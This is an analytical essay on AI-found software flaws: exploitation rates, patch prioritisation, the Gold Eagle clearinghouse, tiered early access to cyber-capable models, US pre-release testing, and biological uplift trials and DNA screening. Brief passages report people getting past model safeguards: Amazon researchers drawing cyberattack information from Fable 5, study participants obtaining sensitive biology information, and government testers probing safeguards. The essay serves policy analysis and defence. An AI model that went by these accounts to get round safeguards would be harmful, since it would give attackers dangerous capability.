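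VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. With twice as many flaws recorded, that means twice as many exploited, or roughly 1,400 this year. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google similarly found exploitations had risen by almost 100%. Cisco's security researchers, Talos, found that additions to CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities rose by only 37%, while published flaws rose by 105%. The catalogue lists only flaws with confirmed attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

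The exploited share is lower for AI-found flaws. VulnCheck put it at about 1% in July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*), and knows of only two exploited flaws among the 442 credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the findings are underwhelming. It could equally be a sign of success, because private disclosure is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which flaws attackers would have found by themselves.

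Attackers often start exploiting the flaws they use before a patch exists. In March, the security company Mandiant estimated that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The average presumably covers only flaws that were exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could raise it a lot. Still, faster installation is only part of the answer, because an operator who installs every patch within an hour is exposed for a week if attackers start a week before the patch exists. Finding the flaw before attackers do and fixing it in private is the only step that prevents this exposure.

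Organisations are also slow to install patches. Verizon found that they had fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to the security vendor Phoenix Security. These flaws are widely considered urgent. Small operators find patching hardest.

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. This is plausible because each program has a limited number of flaws. But developers keep writing new code, and a stronger model may find flaws in old code that earlier models missed.

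### Choosing what to fix first

When maintainers can't fix every flaw, the order in which they work matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 flaws arrive each week, maintainers can fix 300, and attackers will exploit 14, in line with VulnCheck's 1.4%. Maintainers who pick flaws at random will fix about 4 of those 14. If a ranking system puts 12 of the 14 among the first 300, they will fix 12 with the same amount of work.

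| | Fixing at random | Fixing by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws fixed each week | About 4 | 12 |
| Exploited flaws left open each week | About 10 | 2 |
| Growth of the backlog each week | 700 | 700 |
| Exploited flaws left open after ten weeks | About 98 | 20 |

Without a ranking, doubling fixes to 600 a week would cover only about 8 of the 14. Maintainers who chose flaws at random would have to fix about 857 a week to cover as many of the 14 as they would by fixing the 300 ranked highest. This is why CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

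The ranking does not reduce the backlog, which reaches 7,000 after ten weeks either way, but removing duplicates would. If 200 of each week's 1,000 reports described flaws that others had already reported, a central body that caught them would cut the backlog's growth from 700 to 500 a week.

Nobody knows in advance which 14 flaws attackers will choose. Defenders have to rank flaws using clues such as evidence of attacks, whether the affected machines are reachable from the internet, and how much damage their loss would do. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends using these clues over severity scores alone. If attackers learn that defenders ignore flaws with certain features, they have more reason to target those flaws, and an AI agent can try thousands of them with little effort. Defenders would therefore need to check regularly whether a ranking that catches 12 of 14 today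 still matches the flaws attackers are using.

### Gold Eagle

The US government's answer to these problems is a clearinghouse that removes duplicate reports of flaws and ranks the rest for repair. President Trump ordered it in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. Section 2(d) of the order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". It has three jobs:

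- to coordinate scanning, so that participants don't all search the same software
- to discover and validate flaws
- to set priorities for repair and help distribute patches

The White House announced the resulting flaw-sharing group, Gold Eagle, on 14 July (Inside Privacy (2026)). Open-source projects take part alongside AI developers and operators. The Treasury houses the group, and CISA and the Pentagon help to run it. The Treasury makes some sense as the host because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos to search for flaws.

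Reports enter through VINCE, which CISA's analysts also use for ordinary disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the system, and the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handles the cases. Anyone can report a flaw through CERT/CC's *VINCE* page, with or without an account. The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE will take in reports "at AI scale", use automation and AI to analyse and rank them, and deliver them to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure.

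At the launch, a White House official told reporters that a team of industry and government engineers would then triage and fix the validated flaws (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The official said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports, but its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. CISA says Gold Eagle adds to existing disclosure programmes rather than replacing them, and tells researchers with an ordinary report to keep using VINCE.

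Gold Eagle can't make researchers or AI developers report flaws to it, and they can instead keep a flaw secret or tell the maintainer directly. It also can't make maintainers act on its reports or operators install patches. Much therefore depends on whether companies believe taking part is safe. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*) that companies may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix yet, partly because they don't know what legal protection they would get.

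By early December, the government did not appear to have published any results, and there were no public figures for how many flaws Gold Eagle had received, how many were duplicates, or how many had been fixed because of it. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, had urged the organisers to measure repair rates and times before starting, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

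### The dispute over Gold Eagle

Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse could be useful if it checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected, but she doubts that this one has the staff. She told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. In *Gold Eagle*, published by her company, Luta Security, she compares a disclosure programme without internal processes to "an organism without a digestive system". She has a commercial interest in this view because Luta Security advises organisations on such processes, but Anthropic's figures support her. Despite ample money and help from six outside firms, Anthropic has had only about a sixth of its findings reviewed.

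Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. The curl case suggests that he and Moussouris are both partly right. Software can now do much of the work of confirming that a bug exists, and CERT/CC could probably automate that step. But it takes people who know the software to decide whether a bug matters and to persuade a busy maintainer to fix it.

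She also objects to the Treasury's role. She argues that researchers and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and know CISA, while the Treasury has neither those relationships nor any history of coordinating disclosure. But reports enter through VINCE, so many researchers will deal with people they already know. The Treasury's role matters more in deciding which industry's flaws come first.

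Even a trusted clearinghouse would struggle to set one repair order for every organisation. Moussouris notes that CISA's directive to federal agencies ranks flaws by four criteria, and that at least two depend on the organisation. A flaw in software for viewing medical scans could be an emergency for a hospital and irrelevant to a bank. Gold Eagle could still rank flaws by factors that are the same for everyone, such as evidence that attackers are using a flaw, and let each operator adjust the list.

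The most serious objection is that storing unpatched flaws in important software in one database would make it extremely valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Moussouris asks why anyone would break into more than a thousand software projects if they can "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". CERT has already had one leak, of the Sun Microsystems flaw. In November 2026, a cyber incident also hit systems at a Treasury bureau that fights financial crime, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). VINCE runs at Carnegie Mellon, so the incident doesn't show that Gold Eagle's reports were exposed, but companies deciding whether to submit a flaw will have noticed it.

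Anthropic's ledger records flaws without revealing them. Before telling a maintainer, the company publishes only a hash of the finding's details, calculated like a file fingerprint, so that anyone can check later that the details haven't changed. Gold Eagle can't use hashes to find duplicates, because two researchers will describe the same flaw in different words, which produces different hashes. The clearinghouse has to read the reports, but it could reduce the danger of storing them by deleting technical details as soon as a maintainer has them. The danger grows with the backlog. In the illustrative case above, a central database that kept every unfixed flaw would hold 7,000 after ten weeks.

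Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the project is unnecessary. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector is "doing a great job" and that Congress had already assigned CISA to warn people about flaws before the Trump administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships. He would rebuild CISA instead. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, similarly asks why the government didn't put more money into existing structures.

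It partly did, since Gold Eagle adds capacity to VINCE, which CISA sponsors, and CISA helps run Gold Eagle. The new program therefore duplicates leadership more than systems. Stamos's argument is stronger when applied to money and staff. If CERT/CC and CISA lack analysts, taking in more reports under a new name could leave each analyst with a longer queue.

His claim about the private sector is weaker. Researchers and companies are finding flaws very quickly, but public figures show far fewer fixes than reports, and no company has a duty to make sure that a small water utility hears about the fix it needs.

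Lorenc thinks the government is most useful when it tells people about a flaw and what they can do about it, which he calls "a really important role". Agencies know things that maintainers don't, such as which industries foreign hackers are currently preparing to attack. They can also help when a patch is unavailable or hard to install. A power company, for example, may run control equipment that it can't patch without a long shutdown, or whose manufacturer no longer exists. An alert that lists which connections to block could protect that company the same day, while one that only announces the flaw would be of little use.

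Lorenc's company runs a project that overlaps with Gold Eagle, so his support for even a limited government role carries some weight. He doesn't expect most researchers to go to the clearinghouse first, and sees it as a place for flaws that need national coordination. Limiting it to those flaws would also make its workload more manageable. Moussouris says Gold Eagle can keep its own participants from scanning the same code twice, but researchers elsewhere will continue to scan what they like. She thinks it would do better to start with the government's own agencies.

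### The industry projects

Three industry projects started at about the same time as Gold Eagle. Moussouris distinguishes them by the part of the work they do.

| Project | Who runs it | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordinates the disclosure of flaws |
| Athena | Chainguard | Organises findings |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes |
| Gold Eagle | US Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Receives, checks and ranks reports; helps distribute patches |

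Akrites is probably the closest to a traditional coordinator. The Linux Foundation supports many open-source projects and already has the kind of trusting relationships with their maintainers that Moussouris thinks the Treasury lacks. Akrites has less to offer a company whose flaw is in commercial software. Athena works earlier in the process, when findings pile up before anyone has decided what to do with them.

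Lightwell helps supply the scarcest resource, the time of people who can write a good patch. Because customers pay for the fixes, IBM and Red Hat can afford to employ those people and have a reason to work quickly. But a business naturally starts with the software its customers use. A small hospital that depends on an obscure program may gain nothing unless a larger customer also runs that program.

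Gold Eagle overlaps with all three, and the projects could easily recreate the problem they are meant to solve. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-source library inside a power company's control system could report it to the library's maintainer, the equipment manufacturer, Akrites and VINCE. Several people may check the same flaw unless the four share reports, but sharing means more people know about the flaw before a patch exists, which the joint guidance warns makes a leak more likely. Lorenc expects them to agree on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". A sensible version would probably send most flaws to the maintainer alone and bring in a clearinghouse only when the maintainer doesn't respond or many products are affected.

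A flowchart does not give volunteer maintainers more time. Moussouris proposes that governments pay the people who fix open-source software, require companies that profit from it to contribute to its upkeep, and consider making commercial vendors legally liable for insecure products. Liability would take a long time to introduce and would be hard to apply to volunteers. Paying maintainers is simpler, and it is the only one of these measures that directly raises the figure of 300 in the illustrative case.

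## Giving defenders and governments early access to models

Early access means letting selected defenders or government bodies use a model before the general public, or with fewer restrictions. Maintainers who get a powerful new model before attackers have anything like it can fix some of the flaws that attackers would later have found. Governments can use early access to measure how dangerous a model is while the developer can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards.

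Repairing software and measuring a model's dangers require different early-access arrangements. Repairs take months and involve many participants, because only a program's maintainers can fix it properly. A few specialists can do the measuring, but they need the model without its safeguards and have to finish before the release date. A developer learns little about a model's dangers by lending it to a bank's security team, and a government can measure those dangers precisely without fixing any software.

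### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, but that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

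The flaws the model found early on help explain the caution. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had patched both before the announcement.

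By 2 June, Project Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group had too few members from industries such as power, water, health care and communications. The company looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, had also received access.

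Anthropic consulted US officials about the expansion but had no public application process with fixed criteria. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for a place, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a pilot released alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Glasswing began by giving a closed group access to one unreleased model, while OpenAI vetted applicants and then relaxed the safeguards for them on models already available to others. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. In August it split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a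 more powerful cybersecurity model*).

Anthropic has since moved towards the same system, opening three tiers of access to its strongest models on 6 October. Glasswing's members will move to the highest tier. The table draws on OpenAI's current terms and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Main conditions |
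|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as studying malware and checking patches | Review of the applicant; individuals also need an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Separate approval and stronger checks |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including confirming flaws | Identity or business check; organisations must have basic account security |
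| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Proof of experience, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Joint review with the US government, at most 25 users |

Most critical-infrastructure operators need help with defence, which Anthropic's lowest access tier covers. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for the top tier. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days. It aims to decide on Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand has made the wait longer.

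The companies differ more in what the lowest tier includes. Anthropic gives Defense Access users its Mythos models with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on Astra for Daybreak Blue users and relaxes them only for Red users. It was cautious because Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk, and it conceded that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work (Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Users need another approval on top of Red for its newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November.

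Paying OpenAI does not guarantee access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Defenders can also lose access by accident. In August, five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their access. OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked them to verify their identities again, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. But in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user who had been approved for more than a month reported losing access through the error and then failing the new check. Support staff said they could not change the result. A handful of complaints doesn't show how common this was, but a security team that depends on a model during an attack would want a faster way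 to appeal.

### The US framework for access before release

The US government mostly wants early access in order to measure. Executive Order 14409, which also created the clearinghouse for software flaws, asked agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers by the start of August. The order's text in the Federal Register provides for these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold.
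2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
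4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The government's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. This order can shorten the time defenders have to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with abilities like those of Mythos, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. If a developer kept to a 63-day schedule and the government took its full 30 days first, defenders would have 33 days left. The developer could give defenders the full 63 days by delaying the public release by 30 days, but a company in a close race might not want to.

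An earlier draft would have left defenders less time. It allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, but a White House official would not describe its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it.

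There is no public list of participants either. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely, judging by their actions. OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before their general release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised on 30 June to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release. Both steps came before the framework was ready, so they show cooperation with the government but not formal membership.

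### Whether a voluntary framework can be a licence

Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications".

In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a less restricted model for approved users. Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for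 everyone.

In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Meanwhile, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that officials had approved. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default" (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

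The clause against licensing could not have prevented any of this, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3 of the order. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer can decline to take part, but it knows that the government has taken a competitor's model off the market. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that developers who engage early could also benefit by helping to shape the network of trusted partners and building credibility with security agencies.

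"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June. It is less clear whether the finished framework amounts to licensing, because a clear procedure with a 30-day limit could make sudden bans less likely. Companies might be better off in some respects under a real licensing law, which would normally include published criteria and a right of appeal. Heath (2026) criticises the order on these grounds in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that it relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

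Classifying the tests also makes mistakes harder to find. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a published list of dangerous skills could guide attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, with agencies still making the final decision. This would add time and cost but keep the classified details secret.

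### Testing agreements in the US and the UK

Governments were testing models well before the order. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI also depends on voluntary arrangements with developers, which grew out of promises leading companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and neither body can block a release.

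Their work overlaps a lot, and in late 2024 they jointly tested new models from both companies before release. Such tests can also lead developers to fix flaws. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Meanwhile, AISI had been trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

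The main difference now is each body's role in its government. AISI is the UK government's central body for testing frontier models. It publishes many of its results, and disclosed the setup mistake in its Zero Energy test, so outsiders can dispute its conclusions. CAISI has also published evaluations, but the order gives the NSA the decisive judgement. The Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, is consulted on the framework's design, but the order does not list it among those the NSA's director must consult about a particular model.

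The American system probably has better access to intelligence about what attackers can already do. The British system gives operators and other governments more usable information. However, AISI's access to models is more vulnerable to decisions made abroad, since most of the models it needs to test belong to American companies.

### The head-start argument

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose of Glasswing as giving defenders a window of time to fix flaws before similar models become generally available or reach malicious actors. The argument has four premises:

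1. Attackers lack a comparable model during the window.
2. Defenders can repair a useful share of the flaws in that time.
3. The members look after the software that matters most.
4. Access does not leak from the members to attackers.

**Attackers lack a comparable model.** Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can freely use a similar model, most likely an open-weight one. It is probably longer than the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed risky security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the public did not get the full hacking ability of Mythos in June.

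Counting from April 2026, the 6 to 10 month lag that AISI measured in 2025 would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI has since measured a shorter lag, which suggests a date early in that range or before it, if the trend holds for the latest jumps. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

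Open models could therefore be close to Mythos Preview by now. The attacks the NCSC saw this autumn exploited familiar weaknesses, which suggests that most attackers did not yet have that capability or did not need it. Defenders now also have newer restricted models, so each release opens another window in which only the stronger model can find a new set of flaws.

Alex Stamos doubts that early access ever gave defenders much of a lead. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found that other public models, including Chinese ones, presented the same risks. Anthropic similarly argued that Opus 4.8 and competitors' models could have found the flaw used in Amazon's demonstration and written an exploit for it. This is good evidence against the ban on Fable 5. It is weaker evidence about Mythos, because Amazon tested a model with safeguards, and models that share a skill in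 one case may still differ on harder ones.

The public record is weakest on whether defenders can repair enough flaws in time. Almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Even the normal 90-day disclosure deadline was longer than the gap between the two models. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April had until 6 July, but Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

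Members fixing their own code can work much faster, because they don't need anyone's permission and they employ the people who write the patches. Many also use the model to write fixes and check new code before release. Nobody outside those companies knows how many of their 10,000 flaws they had fixed by June. The head start could still be worthwhile if they first fixed the flaws that attackers would have used.

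**Members maintain software that many others use.** When the Linux Foundation helps fix a flaw in the Linux kernel, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals outside Glasswing. The list has only 200 organisations, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands will need such tools. But for shared software, the share of the world's important code that members maintain is a more useful measure than the number of members.

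Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect works well for widely used software but less well for specialised equipment. A controller that runs pumps at 300 small water companies might serve two million people, far fewer than the 100 million Anthropic estimated an attack on most of its partners could affect, yet a flaw in it could cut off water to whole towns. Some of an operator's worst weaknesses also come from how its equipment is set up rather than from the code. If a water company has left its controllers exposed to the internet, scanning the manufacturer's software won't fix that.

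**Access could leak to attackers.** OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and have to work alongside other safeguards. Attackers could bribe an employee, steal an account, or take control of a member's AI tool, as hackers did at Binance.

Adding members covers more software but also raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each member had a 1% chance of letting an attacker in during the early-access window, independently of the others. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 - 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200, it would be about 87%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why Anthropic limits the number of users and requires background checks in its higher tiers.

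A leaked account is less serious than a stolen copy of the model because the developer can see the requests and close the account, perhaps within hours, but could never recall a copy. For this reason, Anthropic normally records what members do with its models, although it exempts some organisations' internal work.

The argument for early access is reasonably strong for companies that maintain widely used software and can patch it themselves. For volunteer maintainers, it depends on much faster repairs. A longer head start would help them only a little if most reports are still unresolved when it ends.

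### The operators left out

Most small operators have nobody to use a powerful hacking model, so they would gain little from access to one and benefit mainly from patches that others write. Selective access is more unfair to organisations that could use the model but can't get it. A security firm with early access can offer its customers a better service than an equally good rival, and the AI developer decides which firm gets access. Axios notes that selective access also lets developers make money from their most dangerous models while keeping tight control over them. Developers therefore have some reason to favour large customers, though the restrictions can still be sincere.

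Exclusion can also push defenders towards models that nobody controls. By July, some security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open-source alternatives, some of them Chinese, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). If the safeguards stop honest researchers more often than they stop criminals, who already use open models, the restrictions are counterproductive.

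These drawbacks still don't justify giving everyone unrestricted access. AISI's test showed that a model without safeguards can cheaply take over a well-secured network. If attackers and defenders got the same model on the same day, attackers would probably benefit first, because they need only one way in and can use it immediately, while defenders have to find the flaw, test a patch and install it everywhere.

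A better compromise is to share what the model finds without sharing the model. Since August, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic also lets approved security firms use its models on a customer's behalf, as long as the firm's staff review the results before handing them over. A water company with no security staff could get help this way without its own account, if it can afford to hire such a firm.

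However, a list of unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits, and anyone can copy an open-source program into a private folder and scan it as if it were their own. Anthropic would still need to know who its customers are and watch for people who scan code they don't maintain.

Much of the unfairness in direct access comes from uncertainty about who qualifies. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it sets no criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital or a small maker of pump controllers could then find out whether it qualifies without lobbying an AI company.

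## Coordinating against biological threats

The evidence on biological misuse comes mainly from trials in which people attempt safer tasks that need similar skills, some with AI and others with only the internet, because researchers can't ask anyone to make a biological weapon. Hacking ability can be measured more directly, by letting a model attack a simulated network.

### How much AI helps a would-be attacker

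*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half the participants could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

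With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Participants with AI tended to get further before failing, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled estimate across all the tasks puts the benefit at about 1.4 times, again with a wide margin of error. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often recommended the wrong materials when a task needed analysis. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

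AI made a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight collections relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four collections with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more practised user could probably have got more help. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

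These results are compatible, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help people with some university biology more than it helps complete beginners, because people with that training can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this, but they could test it on only one task, and nearly all their participants were beginners. The review also cites newer work in which frontier models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. If models no longer recommend the wrong materials, one of the obstacles in the 2025 trial is gone.

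The largest trial by number of participants is more reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 527 teams, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Overall, AI's help stayed below the threshold for concern that the researchers had set, and they were least concerned about biology. The paper also lists an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold. That trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards in 2025.

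Developers tend to rate their models as more dangerous than the laboratory trial would suggest, partly because they use a precautionary standard. They add safeguards when they can't rule out serious help to an attacker, even if nobody has demonstrated it. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis. The thesis also describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before its August 2025 release. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add to biological risk.

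An open-weight release can't be undone, so a developer's comparison of its model with those already available matters a great deal. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial covered only one virus, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage. The best laboratory evidence so far is about models that are more than a year old.

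### Why the cyber model transfers badly

Existing arrangements for managing cyberattacks would be hard to reuse for the uncertain biological risk, because several of their features have no good biological equivalent.

| | Cyber threats | Biological threats |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a weakness | A maintainer can write a patch and send it to every user | A vaccine or treatment can take years, and may never exist |
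| Publishing a weakness | Tells users why they should install the patch | Can help an attacker while giving the public nothing to install |
| Evidence from past attacks | Plentiful | Very scarce |
| Main parties besides governments and AI developers | Software maintainers, operators, security firms | DNA makers, laboratories, health agencies |

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws ends in publication because secrecy is only useful until a patch is ready. A biological weakness may never be fixed. If a scientist works out why existing vaccines would fail against an altered virus, publishing the finding could be harmful until a better vaccine exists, which makes the finding an information hazard. Keeping it secret is also risky, because the people who could develop a better vaccine may never hear about it.

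The scarcity of attacks matters because indicators come from observed attacks. The FBI could list ARTEX's addresses because criminals were already using the tool. A DNA maker has almost no real cases to teach it how to recognise a dangerous customer, so it has to rely on judgements about which sequences could do harm and on tests in which researchers play the attacker.

AI developers and DNA makers also lack an established way to talk to each other. DNA makers are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, and CISA's playbook doesn't cover biological harm. If a developer closes the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack, that person might next order DNA from a company that doesn't know about the closure. The Frontier Model Forum's workstream on AI and biology published a brief in March 2025 on tiers for reporting biological safety tests. This kind of work could help developers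 decide how much of a test result to share, and with whom, but it doesn't by itself connect them to DNA makers.

### How synthesis screening works

Makers of synthetic DNA use synthesis screening to check what sequence a customer is ordering and who the customer is. Software compares both the ordered DNA and the protein it would produce with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If the match is close enough, an employee reviews the order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the company also checks the customer's identity and institution and whether the stated purpose makes sense. These customer checks matter because a sequence that is routine for a vaccine laboratory could be alarming in an order from a private address.

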